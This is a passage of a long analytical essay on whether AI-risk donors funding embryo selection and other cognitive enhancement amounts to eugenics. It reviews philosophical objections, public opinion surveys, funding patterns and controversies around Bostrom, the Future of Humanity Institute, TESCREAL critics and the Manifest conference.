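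Savulescu and Harris also face an objection from Sparrow, who in *A not-so-new eugenics* (2010) finds an uneasy tension between their belief that parents should bring about the best results and their insistence that people may use the technology or not as they please. He asks why parents who must have the best child they can shouldn't use a donated embryo that scores higher than any of their own. Savulescu can reply that parental freedom sometimes outweighs the duty, but a government that accepted the duty could easily justify incentives and campaigns. The couple with ten embryos can avoid this objection because they need not believe that anyone else should do the same.

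### What selection expresses about disabled people

Adrienne Asch and Erik Parens set out a disability rights objection to prenatal testing. Asch contrasted a woman who does not want any child at present with one who wants a child but rejects a particular fetus or embryo after a test. The second woman lets one trait stand for everything else about the person it could become. People who live with that trait may take her decision as a judgement that the world would be better without more people like them. Asch and Parens add that it is not hard to see why disabled people might find testing dangerous, given how societies have treated them.

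The usual reply is that a person can value disabled people equally and still want to prevent a disability. Most doctors who treat deafness, for example, do not despise deaf people. But this reply is less convincing to somebody who regards a disability as central to who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that contempt for disabled people and testing for disabilities may go together in practice, even if philosophers can separate them.

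When embryos are selected for intelligence, people with intellectual disabilities have the most reason to object. In a talk transcribed by ELSIhub, a website on the ethics of genetics, Emily Klancher Merchant recalled that in 2019 and 2020 the start-up Genomic Prediction offered to screen embryos for what it called intellectual disability. That product concerned a recognisable group of people. The couple's choice was less directly about that group, because most of their ten embryos would probably have become people of ordinary ability, and they turned down nine for scoring lower than the tenth. If the choice expresses anything, it is a preference about everyone below the top. People with intellectual disabilities could still reasonably feel that it was about them.

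### The gift and the designer

Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind genetic choice, which he calls a "drive to mastery". He thinks parents should be open to what they did not ask for, and he fears that a parent who designs a child will make love conditional on the result. Buchanan answers that medicine is also an attempt to master nature. Others compare genetic selection to piano lessons and private coaching, but this does not undermine Sandel's argument, because he already thinks that many parents push their children too hard. His worry is also a practical one, because the scores are so imprecise that a couple who paid for the cleverest embryo may well have an ordinary child and feel let down.

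Jürgen Habermas worries about the child's freedom. A girl whose parents want a pianist can argue with them or refuse to practise, but she can't argue with a genome that somebody else planned. Habermas thinks she may find it harder to see her life as her own work. Defenders of enhancement answer that she can still refuse the career her genes suit. Erik Malmqvist replies that raising a child involves years of communication between parent and child, which engineering an embryo does not. This difference counts more against editing than against selection, because chance produced each of the couple's ten genomes and the parents only picked one.

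Benson-Tilsen says there is no neutral starting point, because chance and evolution also set a child's traits without consent. He wants society to ask the children later what they think of their parents' choices, and to take their answers into account. A commenter on his essay *Genomic emancipation* objected that although most children would be grateful for greater ability, a girl whose parents had selected her for conformity might never complain. On this view, intelligence is one of the easier traits to defend, because a clever child can use it to reject what her parents believe.

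Neither Sandel nor Habermas needs the word "eugenics". Their objections would apply to a couple who had never given a thought to the population.

### A donor who wants geniuses

The couple had private reasons, but a donor who is worried about AI is concerned with how many people of a certain sort should be born and what they would do for everyone else. tsvibt begins his overview of the field by asking how to make "many humans who are very good at solving difficult problems", and he tells rich readers that their money could bring "supergenius humans on demand" sooner. If eugenics means trying to improve the heredity of a population, the donor may be practising it even though the couple are not.

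Agar's neutral state could not act on this kind of reason, but some other defenders of enhancement accept it. Buchanan favours funding enhancement research partly because he expects it to help the economy. Jakob Elster proposes that parents should have the child whose life would add most value to the world. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Savulescu call for research into making people morally better, because climate change and weapons of mass destruction threaten everyone. The AI-risk donor makes much the same argument for enhancing intelligence to reduce the danger from AI.

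Critics find this part of the debate closest to the old eugenics. Sparrow (2011) argues in *Fear of a Female Planet* that Harris reveals strong eugenic tendencies when he suggests basing parents' obligations on what would enhance "society" or "the species". A donor can fairly reply that paying for research puts no obligation on any parent. Few people object when universities also seek more brilliant scientists, but universities recruit people who already exist and can say no.

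Benson-Tilsen himself gives a good account of why the motive is dangerous. Changing a whole population takes a great deal of force, so people with population-level goals tend to justify harsh policies. When the benefit goes to all of society, one person's right to refuse seems minor by comparison. He adds that eugenicists who thought the future of their country or the world was at stake felt an urgency that could override their liberal principles. People who believe AI may kill everyone have at least as urgent a reason to act.

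### The motivational firewall

Benson-Tilsen's solution is what he called a "motivational firewall" in the discussion under *New cause area* (2026), a post asking effective altruists to take enhancement seriously. A reader had claimed that a charity removing lead from the environment can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen replied that he cared specifically about having more very, very smart people, but added that this was his background motivation and not his concrete aim.

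He distinguishes his motivation, which is to reduce the risk from AI, from his aim, which is to develop technology that parents can use for their own purposes, with safeguards against abuse. He argues to society that this technology would be good even if AI were no danger, chiefly because children would be healthier and more capable. Under his own rules, he must state his motivation openly and set clear limits on what he will do. He sums up the position as "reprogenetics for its own sake, for the sake of X-risk reduction", where X-risk means existential risk. He can therefore hope that humanity benefits, but he may pursue that hope only indirectly, without steering what parents choose.

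The test of whether a donor is practising eugenics is what the donor does when parents want something other than intelligence. With a fixed budget, a donor could get more geniuses by subsidising only couples who select for intelligence. The firewall rules this out because it requires subsidies to be neutral. One sympathetic participant in the discussion imagined a charity that would offer free cognitive upgrades on condition that people also accepted a moral one, and admitted that this raised hard questions about paternalism. Such a condition can also easily turn a donor's purpose into pressure on people who can't afford the upgrades themselves.

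Low demand could also be a problem. Benson-Tilsen says he has met plenty of people who are lukewarm or worse about raising their future child's intelligence. If most couples used the technology to avoid heart disease, a donor who respected the firewall would have to accept that the next generation would be healthier but include few extra AI researchers. Paying for advertisements that encourage couples to have more intelligent children would break the firewall.

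Donors' motives are harder to separate from parents' choices at the research stage. Donors can decide whether scientists work on scores for intelligence or for heart disease, and whether they aim for a gain of 5 IQ points or 100. Parents can choose only from what exists, so a donor's motives affect who is born even if nobody pressures parents. A donor could reduce this influence by funding general tools, such as safer editing, that work for any trait. Doing so might delay the work on intelligence, and a donor's willingness to accept that delay would be a fair sign that they sincerely want to limit their influence.

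Another critic told Benson-Tilsen that "you aren't in charge of society", and that voters or dictators would decide how to use the technology once it existed. He answered that this was why he wanted to work out principles a whole society could accept, and why he wanted the technology developed first in a liberal democracy. He doubted that dictators would do much with it, since they could already force IVF and embryo testing on their subjects and, as far as he knew, did not. But he admitted that they would have more reason to do so as the methods improved. A donor's promises about its own grants can't bind a later government whose officials accept the argument about AI and see no need for a firewall.

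Benson-Tilsen also can't control how other people describe the work. Mother Jones (2026), in its issue on "our new AI overlords", opened an article with his former job at the "Peter Thiel–funded" Machine Intelligence Research Institute rather than with parents. A journalist can fairly start there, since he is open about his motivation.

The firewall can keep a donor from pressing or bribing parents, provided the donor really accepts what they choose, but the donor's reason for funding enhancement still concerns the population. A funder who thinks it wrong to have any population-level reason for influencing who is born should therefore not fund it, and better publicity would not change that. A funder who objects only to pressure on parents could meet most of that objection with careful grant terms.

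### Tools that adults choose for themselves

Most of these arguments are about births, so they do not apply to drugs, devices or software for consenting adults. Taking modafinil, for example, does not involve rejecting embryos, and Habermas's complaint does not arise because the person who lives with the result chose it. The donor's motive is also ordinary, since people commonly fund universities to help adults think better so that they can solve a problem. A participant in the *New cause area* discussion urged Benson-Tilsen to pursue such methods in parallel because they would avoid several of the ethical problems, but conceded that the technology was still "sci-fi".

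Two worries do carry over to implants and drugs. If only the rich can afford an effective implant, they will pull further ahead, and if half the staff of a laboratory take a drug that works, the others may feel they have to take it too. Consent must also be real, because an army that made an implant a condition of service would bring back coercion even without changing anyone's genes.

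## Do people object equally to genes, drugs, brain devices and AI tools?

Americans seem to dislike brain implants more than embryo selection, even though an adult chooses an implant and no child inherits it. If they mainly objected to deciding who is born, we would expect the opposite. Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *AI and Human Enhancement*, surveyed 10,260 adults for the Pew Research Center in November 2021, asking some about AI and others about enhancement. Of those asked about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately, only 13 per cent said that widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent said it would be bad. Opinion of embryo selection is much more favourable, even when the aim is intelligence.

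### Three ways to a better college

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) provide the cleanest comparison between routes in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, because they asked about different means to the same end. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 6,823 Americans to consider embryo screening, gene editing or a course for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants said whether they thought the service was morally wrong and how likely they would be to use it if it raised their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. They were told to assume that the service was free and, for screening and gene editing, that it was safe and they were already having IVF.

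Seventy-six per cent of people had no moral objection to the course, compared with 58 per cent for screening and 41 per cent for editing. Acceptance fell about as much from the course to screening (18 points) as from screening to editing (17 points). On average, people put their own likelihood of using the course at 69 per cent, screening at 43 per cent and editing at 34 per cent.

Answers to the moral question probably overstate approval of selecting for intelligence, because its wording covered genetic services for "medical and nonmedical traits", and some people will have been thinking of disease. On the more relevant question about college, 38 per cent said they would more likely than not use screening if it would send one extra child in fifty to a top college.

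In October 2023, Haining, Toh and colleagues asked 1,438 people in Singapore nearly the same questions (*Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, 2025). Julian Savulescu, who thinks parents have a duty to choose the best child they can, was on the team, but the wording came from the American survey. Singaporeans ranked the three services in the same order as Americans and were more willing to use each one. The researchers attribute this greater willingness to Singapore's intense competition over education.

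They also found that Malays, most of whom are Muslim, put their likelihood of using screening at 70 per cent but editing at only 35 per cent. They suggest this is because Islam forbids altering God's creation, whereas screening only chooses among embryos. However, *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* (2026) reports that among about 575 Muslim undergraduates, only a fifth agreed with polygenic embryo screening and more than half disagreed. One student said that screening to improve the future would go against Allah's will. Evidently not all believers distinguish between choosing and altering, though the Singaporeans were considering a free service that would help their own child.

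In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (2024), Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues asked 1,435 Americans directly about screening embryos for intelligence. They showed participants an animated introduction and sample embryo reports, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check. Approval was 36.9 per cent, higher than for any other behavioural trait, while 40.5 per cent disapproved and the rest were uncertain. Only 19.4 per cent approved of screening for skin colour.

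The most negative recent American result is from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (Brown, 2025) reports that four in five people in the center's survey had at least some concerns about how parents and companies might use embryo screening.

| Survey | Year and country | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
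| Rainie and colleagues | 2021, US | 10,260 adults, split between topics | Would brain chips for faster thinking be good for society? | 13% good, 56% bad, 31% unsure |
| Rainie and colleagues | 2021, US | As above | Would editing babies' genes to prevent disease be good for society? | 30% good, 30% bad, 39% unsure |
| Meyer and colleagues | 2022, US | 6,823 adults, split between services | Is embryo screening morally wrong? | 58% no objection, 17% wrong |
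| Meyer and colleagues | 2022, US | As above | Is gene editing morally wrong? | 41% no objection, 29% wrong |
| Haining and colleagues | 2023, Singapore | 1,438 adults, split between services | Is embryo screening morally wrong? | 68% no objection, 20% wrong |
| Haining and colleagues | 2023, Singapore | As above | Is gene editing morally wrong? | 54% no objection, 31% wrong |
| Furrer and colleagues | Published 2024, US | 1,435 adults | Do you approve of screening embryos for intelligence? | 36.9% approve, 40.5% disapprove, 22.6% uncertain |
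| Brown | 2025, US | 1,100 adults | Are you concerned about embryo screening? | About 80% have at least some concerns |
| *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* | Published 2026, Malaysia | About 575 Muslim undergraduates | Is polygenic embryo screening acceptable? | 20.5% agree, 54.8% disagree |

### Is it really 30 to 70?

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen told effective altruists that enhancement was probably much less taboo than they thought. He said public opinion splits roughly 45 to 55 on preventing disease and 30 to 70 on raising intelligence.

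For embryo screening in the United States, 30 to 70 is too pessimistic. It omits undecided people, who were almost a quarter of the sample when Furrer and colleagues asked about intelligence. Those who took a side split about 48 to 52. The figure for disease is further off, since 77 per cent approved of selecting embryos for physical health.

His rule of thumb is fair for gene editing but would be far too optimistic for brain chips. In the American college survey, 28 per cent said they would more likely than not use editing. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2016 survey covering 185 countries in which only 18 per cent agreed with editing genes for intelligence. Rainie and colleagues found that 48 per cent would want editing to prevent disease in their own baby and 49 per cent would not, which is close to 45 to 55.

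### What people mind

The purpose of a technology seems to matter more than anything else these surveys measured. 81 per cent of respondents approved of testing embryos for cancer, but only 37 per cent approved of using the same test on the same embryos for intelligence. Rainie and colleagues found that 77 per cent of Americans favoured brain chips to help paralysed people move and 64 per cent favoured them for mental decline in old age, but only 25 per cent favoured them for searching the internet by thought.

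In the same survey, 47 per cent of people were at least somewhat excited about the goal of thinking faster when no method was named. The goal evidently appeals much less when it involves a brain chip. Of those surveyed, 53 per cent said chips would be more acceptable if they did not need surgery, and 59 per cent said they would be if people could switch their effects on and off.

Heritability and consent both matter, and it is hard to say which matters more. Rainie and colleagues asked people what would make it more acceptable to edit babies' genes to protect them against disease. Fifty-three per cent said it would be more acceptable if it were restricted to adults who could consent, and 48 per cent said the same if the changes did not pass to later generations.

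Editing is probably less popular than screening because it alters an embryo rather than choosing one, and perhaps also because people suspect it isn't as safe as the survey told them to assume. Haining and colleagues favour the first explanation, comparing screening to picking a winning ticket from a lottery that nature has already drawn. Consent can't explain the difference, because the future child has no say in either. The history of eugenics doesn't obviously explain it either, since both involve choosing a child's genes.

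Many people worry about unfair access to enhancement and about its safety, but they have similar worries about other technologies. Fifty-seven per cent expected brain chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 46 per cent expected the same of driverless cars. On safety, 83 per cent wanted brain chips tested more strictly than existing medical devices, 80 per cent wanted gene editing tested more strictly than existing treatments, and 87 per cent wanted driverless cars held to a higher standard than ordinary cars. A funder would face these two objections with almost any powerful new technology.

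The findings on eugenics are the most puzzling. In the survey by Furrer and colleagues, 54.8 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that embryo screening would promote eugenic thinking or practices, yet 72 per cent approved of screening in general and 77.5 per cent would have voted to allow it. The researchers want to find out what respondents understand by "eugenics". Many may take it to mean compulsion, so they could fear it without objecting to a couple's private choice.

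People do seem less approving when they think about the concerns first. In a second sample of 192 people, half rated a list of 13 concerns before giving their opinion and half afterwards. General approval was 71 per cent among those who saw the list last and 43 per cent among those who saw it first. Disapproval rose only from 10 to 14 per cent, so nearly all the lost approval became uncertainty. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, the real drop could be anywhere from about 14 to 41 points. Eugenics was only one of the concerns, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

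The routes share some of these features and differ sharply on others:

| Feature | Embryo selection | Germline editing | Drugs | Implants | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later generations inherit it | Yes, but the genes are the parents' own | Yes | No | No | No |
| The person affected can't consent | Yes | Yes | Not if limited to adults | Not if limited to adults | Not if limited to adults |
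| Purpose the public accepts more readily | Avoiding disease | Preventing disease | Treating illness | Treating paralysis or mental decline | Not applicable |
| Likely barrier to fair access | Cost of IVF and testing | Cost of IVF and editing | Price and prescriptions | Cost of surgery | Price of the best models |
| Main safety worry | Burdens of IVF | Unintended changes to DNA | Side effects | Surgery and damage to the brain | Bad advice |
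| Historical link with eugenics | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The public dislikes implants even though they lack the features of reprogenetics that philosophers most often object to. Comparing implants with gene editing is not quite fair, because Rainie and colleagues asked about implants for healthy people but about editing to prevent disease. Comparing implants with embryo screening for intelligence is safer, and that gap is wide even allowing for the different questions.

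Some people object to all of these technologies as unnatural. Rainie and colleagues asked whether brain chips for faster thinking would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line that people should not cross. 81 per cent of the most religious respondents and half of the least religious said yes. Funders can address worries about cost with subsidies and worries about safety with trials, but no change to a grant would satisfy someone who thinks the whole project oversteps a limit set by God or nature.

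### Cheating, hacking and getting lazy

Rainie and colleagues mention medicines taken for concentration, along with laser eye surgery and dietary supplements, as enhancements already in wide use, but they did not ask what people thought of them. The usual complaint about such drugs is that taking them is cheating. This makes sense in an exam for a fixed number of places, where a student who takes a stimulant may push out one who doesn't. It makes much less sense for an alignment researcher, because a discovery would be just as useful if the person who made it had taken modafinil.

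The complaint about coercion is stronger when a laboratory believes it has five years to prevent a catastrophe, because it then has an unusually good excuse for expecting its staff to take enhancement drugs. Americans expect similar pressure with other technologies. Sixty per cent thought that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became common, and 73 per cent said the same of parents and gene editing against disease. Some American states have already banned employers from requiring staff to have microchips or other implants. A funder could attach a similar rule to a grant for drug research, although ambitious people might still put pressure on themselves to take the drugs.

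Brain stimulation through the scalp should be easier to accept than a chip, because it needs no surgery and the user can turn it off. Rainie and colleagues found that these two changes would improve people's opinion of chips. But many people might still dislike the idea of a machine acting on the brain, even if it is easy to remove.

With implants, people worry about privacy and control. About half of Americans expected hackers to get at users' information "a lot of the time", and about as many expected chips to cause unwanted changes to the brain that often. Almost two-thirds thought users and doctors should each have a major role in setting the rules, compared with 46 per cent for the companies that make the chips. Giving manufacturers less say seems sensible, because someone whose implant is no longer supported may need an operation, whereas someone whose phone maker goes bankrupt can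 buy another phone.

The respondents also doubted that chips would make people wiser. Majorities expected more productive workers and more innovation, but only 24 per cent thought people's judgement would improve, and 31 per cent thought it would get worse. This objection should interest AI-risk donors because they want people who can tell a safe plan from a dangerous one, and faster thinking could just as easily help someone carry out the dangerous plan.

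Some people worry that AI tools will make us dependent and less skilled. One woman in her sixties told Rainie and colleagues that AI was "removing the human race from doing the things that we should be doing". In their survey, 37 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned. But the survey took place a year before ChatGPT was released, so it is a poor guide to what people think of AI tools now.

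A student who has a model draft every essay gets less practice at working out an argument, and may not notice the loss until the model is unavailable. In AI safety, a researcher who uses one language model to check another may also miss any fault the two share, and the more she relies on such help, the less able she is to find the fault herself. AI tools require neither surgery nor embryo selection, so they meet less public resistance at first, but they may do less than any other route to make humans capable of managing without AI.

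### Does the money follow the stigma?

The grants known so far from AI-risk funders do not closely follow public distaste, which is weakest for thinking tools, stronger for embryo selection and strongest for implants.

Funders have given some support to thinking tools. As part of its work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy made several grants to Ought, the non-profit where the research assistant Elicit began, because Ought was studying how to split hard questions into parts that are easier to answer and check. That would be a good enough reason for an AI-safety grant even if the funder had no wish to avoid a more controversial route.

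Genetics has also received funding, at least for research. Open Philanthropy, the largest AI-safety grantmaker, has made grants for the genetics of education. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it also supported three of the five researchers behind the college survey, so it helped to find out whether Americans would choose embryos for their college prospects. But measuring demand for a technology is very different from paying to develop it.

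Private investors have put many times more money into one brain-device company, Merge Labs, than the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to spend on its whole enhancement round. A philanthropist might reasonably decide that a field with so much commercial money doesn't need another $2 million, so a lack of grants for implants would be poor evidence that funders are squeamish about them.

Benson-Tilsen, who can recommend grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's enhancement round, ranks the routes in almost the reverse of the public's order. He puts reprogenetics first, chiefly because he thinks it likely to work and because preventing disease gives parents a separate reason to want it. He would like to see research on whether brain interfaces could raise intelligence at all. He would need some convincing to support brain stimulation, and strong evidence to support software. He wants methods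 that help people solve hard problems, not ones that merely keep them awake longer or restore them to their usual level. This rules out much of what existing drugs seem to do.

He is also sceptical of brain emulation, which means recreating a person's brain in software. He thinks it is difficult, but he objects mainly because he thinks it is dangerous, and stigma plays no part. The worry is natural for someone concerned about AI, since a mind in software might be copied and speeded up much as an AI system can be. But he is only one of the round's evaluators and an advocate of reprogenetics, so other funders may well rank the routes differently.

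Funding is therefore only loosely related to stigma. The size of the expected gain, the danger of the technology and the presence of other investors explain most of the pattern. Stigma is most plausible as an explanation for one gap. A large funder paid for years of basic research on genes and education, and for a survey about selecting embryos, but has made no known grant to help parents select for intelligence. But a donor who expects powerful AI within ten years has another reason not to make such a grant.

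Drugs are a useful test of the stigma explanation. They have little connection with eugenics and work within hours, so neither fear of the eugenics label nor short AI timelines would keep a donor away. If funders neglect drugs too, it is probably because the gains are small.

### Why a poll is a poor warning

A funder can't safely judge whether a grant will cause trouble from these surveys, which may seem reassuring, or from the one by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, which may seem alarming.

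The alarming survey mostly shows how much depends on wording. Brown wrote that four in five people had "at least some concerns". The Federalist (2025), a conservative magazine, reported the answer as "at least a little concern". EPPC (2025) called the same result "deep concerns" in its press release. But someone with a little concern may well be in favour. In the survey by Furrer and colleagues, most people approved of screening, yet at least two-thirds were at least slightly concerned about each of the 13 items listed.

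The reassuring surveys have the opposite weakness. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, warns that high approval may reflect a first reaction to the general idea rather than a considered judgement. The team behind the college survey has the same reservation about its own results, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That survey also asked respondents to imagine that they had already begun an IVF cycle and could use the service for free. When Furrer and colleagues asked whether people would go through IVF just to get embryo screening, only 30 per cent said they probably or definitely would consider it.

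Opinion can also change quickly. Meyer and colleagues note that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but more than 60 per cent supported it a month after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. In their own experiment, people were about 5 points more willing to use embryo screening when told that nine in ten prospective parents used it than when told that one in ten did. But familiarity doesn't always increase support. Rainie and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about social media companies' use of algorithms to detect false information were more likely to call it a bad idea than a good one.

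A funder could learn little from even an accurate poll about who will attack a grant, because a small and determined group can do it without the public's support. Brown wants Congress to consider banning or restricting the sale of tests that claim to predict an embryo's intelligence. A funder could not have foreseen this from the average Republican's views on regulation, since 62 per cent of Republicans in the Pew survey were more worried that government would go too far in regulating brain chips than that it would not go far enough.

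Policy can also be stricter than public opinion. Singapore does not allow polygenic embryo screening, although Haining and colleagues found that only a fifth of people there thought it morally wrong. Furrer and colleagues found that American doctors and other health professionals view it less favourably than the public does. Journalists writing about a controversial grant are more likely to contact a professor of medicine than an ordinary voter.

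Finally, the surveys asked about parents, who attract more sympathy than a technology billionaire, and not about a billionaire who pays for embryo research because he is afraid of AI. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, quotes Brown as saying that Americans aren't interested in letting "Big Tech hack reproduction" and warning of "an era of eugenics". His complaint is partly about who is behind the technology, and someone who would let a couple choose their own embryo might well share his objection to a billionaire's involvement.

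## How has the charge of eugenics already reached AI safety and effective altruism?

Since 2023, journalists and critics have repeatedly accused people in AI safety and effective altruism of eugenics, or of making racists welcome. These accusations are a better guide than polls to what gets a funder into trouble. Most began with a prominent person's remarks about race or a conference's guest list. Plans to make people more intelligent have mostly led to arguments on one internet forum, although a magazine took an interest in one of them in 2026.

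### An institute that worked on both

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It became one of the first places to take AI risk seriously, but Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that its main subject in the early years was the ethics of human enhancement. The European Union funded a project there on cognitive enhancement during that period.

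The staff largely stopped this work in the early 2010s as they turned to AI. Ough does not suggest that anyone had complained. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers, said the institute usually picked a neglected topic, got a field going and then moved on. Bostrom and a colleague, Carl Shulman, still published a paper on embryo selection for cognitive enhancement in 2014, the year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. The paper did not stop Bostrom from briefing a United Nations committee in 2015, or Elon Musk from giving the institute money.

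A leading AI-safety institute studied enhancement for years without obvious harm to its standing. This is only mildly reassuring for a funder today, because the institute mostly wrote about ethics and few reporters were paying attention.

Musk's gift was the first major funding for work on AI safety, according to Ough. Musk has also been unusually blunt about the fear of being associated with eugenics. Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026) reports that he said he avoided working on genetic optimisation because of "the Hitler problem". He was talking about his own work, not a grant. The article also cites a newspaper report that he has been a client of a company that screens embryos. If that is right, he minded the association more than the technology.

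### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, a 23-year-old student in London, was posting on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to improve human beings radically. During a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear the sentence. He has said that he apologised within a day.

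The email resurfaced in January 2023, after Émile Torres found it. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the far future is a central moral priority, but had become one of its fiercest critics. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive and published the message himself, with a new apology.

Bostrom (2023), in *Apology for an Old Email*, repudiated the message completely and called the slur repulsive. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care causes unfair gaps between people, sometimes including gaps in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and he left the question to others. He did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favoured wide parental choice in embryo testing, including for some enhancements.

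As Ough describes it, the 1996 email was about race and did not mention eugenics or enhancement. Bostrom raised both subjects in the apology, presumably because he expected his critics to raise them. He may have been right, but he also made it easier for readers to connect his views on embryo testing with the email.

The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* presented the story as an exclusive about one man's remarks. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected it with longtermism. It noted that critics had already called longtermist thought eugenicist because of Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that a population's heredity gets worse when less able people have more children. Bostrom wrote the email when he was young, but he had also published on the heredity of populations,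 so the email looked to critics like part of a pattern.

Effective altruists condemned the email but disagreed about the apology. In *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, titotal complained that some readers were checking the apology for factual accuracy instead of asking whether it was a good apology. *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* reads the apology as damage control by someone who might still hold the views to some degree, and its passage on genes as a dog-whistle. Others defended Bostrom, including one commenter who said the real issue was whether he had a duty to lie about his view of ambiguous evidence.

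Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The affair arose from his remarks about race and how he apologised for them; nobody had funded an enhancement project.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. An article in the student newspaper Cherwell quotes Bostrom and Sandberg blaming the bureaucracy of the Faculty of Philosophy, but its headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, implied that the accusation was the reason. The Guardian gave a similar impression by putting the phrase "eugenics on steroids" at the top of its account of the institute's legacy.

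In a short, vague public explanation, Oxford said that it regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that officials had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage it. When he asked them whether the email had played any part, they said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

The dates support this. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the email came out. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

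Ough describes a long quarrel over administration. The university reproved staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay the bill for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. The staff, who were just as annoyed, joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had read and written to get one small grant into their account. The faculty also valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might change the world. Hostility to longtermism alone does not explain the institute's closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar questions in a more conventional academic style, was still part of the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024.

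The email probably still made it harder to rescue the institute, which was already in serious trouble. The institute lost its director for much of 2023, while senior staff were looking for a way to save it. They wanted answers from the university, but according to Ough's sources, it refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone except the director it had suspended. A former staff member told Ough that the controversy had further damaged the institute's reputation. Late that year, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

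*End of the Future of Humanity*, by critics at the Center for Genetics and Society, offers another theory, that Sam Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have affected Oxford's attitude. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor to effective altruism whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in late 2022 amid fraud. The theory is only a guess, and FTX collapsed too late to explain the freeze.

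### The TESCREAL argument

The most systematic version of the charge is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in the month the institute closed. The paper traces the ambition to build AGI, and much of the thinking about making it safe, to the eugenics movement. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

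Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system that has a definite purpose, such as reading X-rays, but cannot properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. They think so many people nevertheless take building AGI for granted because the seven movements share a vision of a future utopia full of enhanced or artificial minds, with AGI as the way to reach it. The vision descends from transhumanism, whose early champions included Julian Huxley, a biologist who led the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think that the old eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and contempt for disabled people, survive among people who now want to build AGI. In their view, talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps AI companies avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do to marginalised groups. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks rather than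 AGI.

The history is partly right. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, and their institute moved from work on enhancement to work on AI. Its closing statement says it also contributed to the beginnings of effective altruism and longtermism. Many of the same people have been involved in several of these movements.

The origin of an idea does not settle what people now mean by it or whether it is true. A programmer who fears that AI will kill her children need not have any opinion about heredity. The acronym TESCREAL also groups together people who want opposite things: some are racing to build AGI, and others want governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres could answer that the two sides still share donors, friends and a habit of ranking minds by intelligence, and that calling a machine dangerously powerful helps to advertise it. That is a reasonable complaint about some companies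 but a poor description of people who want to shut those companies down. The engineering objection does not depend on the charge of eugenics, and many AI-safety researchers would agree with much of it.

A funder cannot escape this kind of criticism by refusing to support enhancement. On Gebru and Torres's account, a donor who funds only AI safety already belongs to the TESCREAL bundle. Grants for embryo selection would give critics a much better example for an accusation they already make.

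### The guest list at Manifest

Manifest is a conference about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In June 2024 it took place at Lighthaven, a venue owned by Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. That month the Guardian published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties".

Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), a hostile reply, summarises the allegations that Bankman-Fried gave Lightcone tainted money and that Lightcone used it to buy the venue and host "TESCREAL" conferences that gave a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists. Quillette's writer, who had been there, called the report shabby and remembered a mathematics lecture and a lively debate about AI safety. Habryka denied that FTX money had paid for part of the venue.

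Another attendee, writing under a pseudonym, was much less comfortable. *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* says the Guardian made mistakes, such as presenting Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates, as effective altruists, but agrees that the event "platformed a lot of problematic people". It counts eight special guests at Manifest and a sister event who belonged under the label of eugenics or "human biodiversity", a polite name for the belief in inborn differences between races. The count is one person's judgement, and the writer disclaims any expertise.

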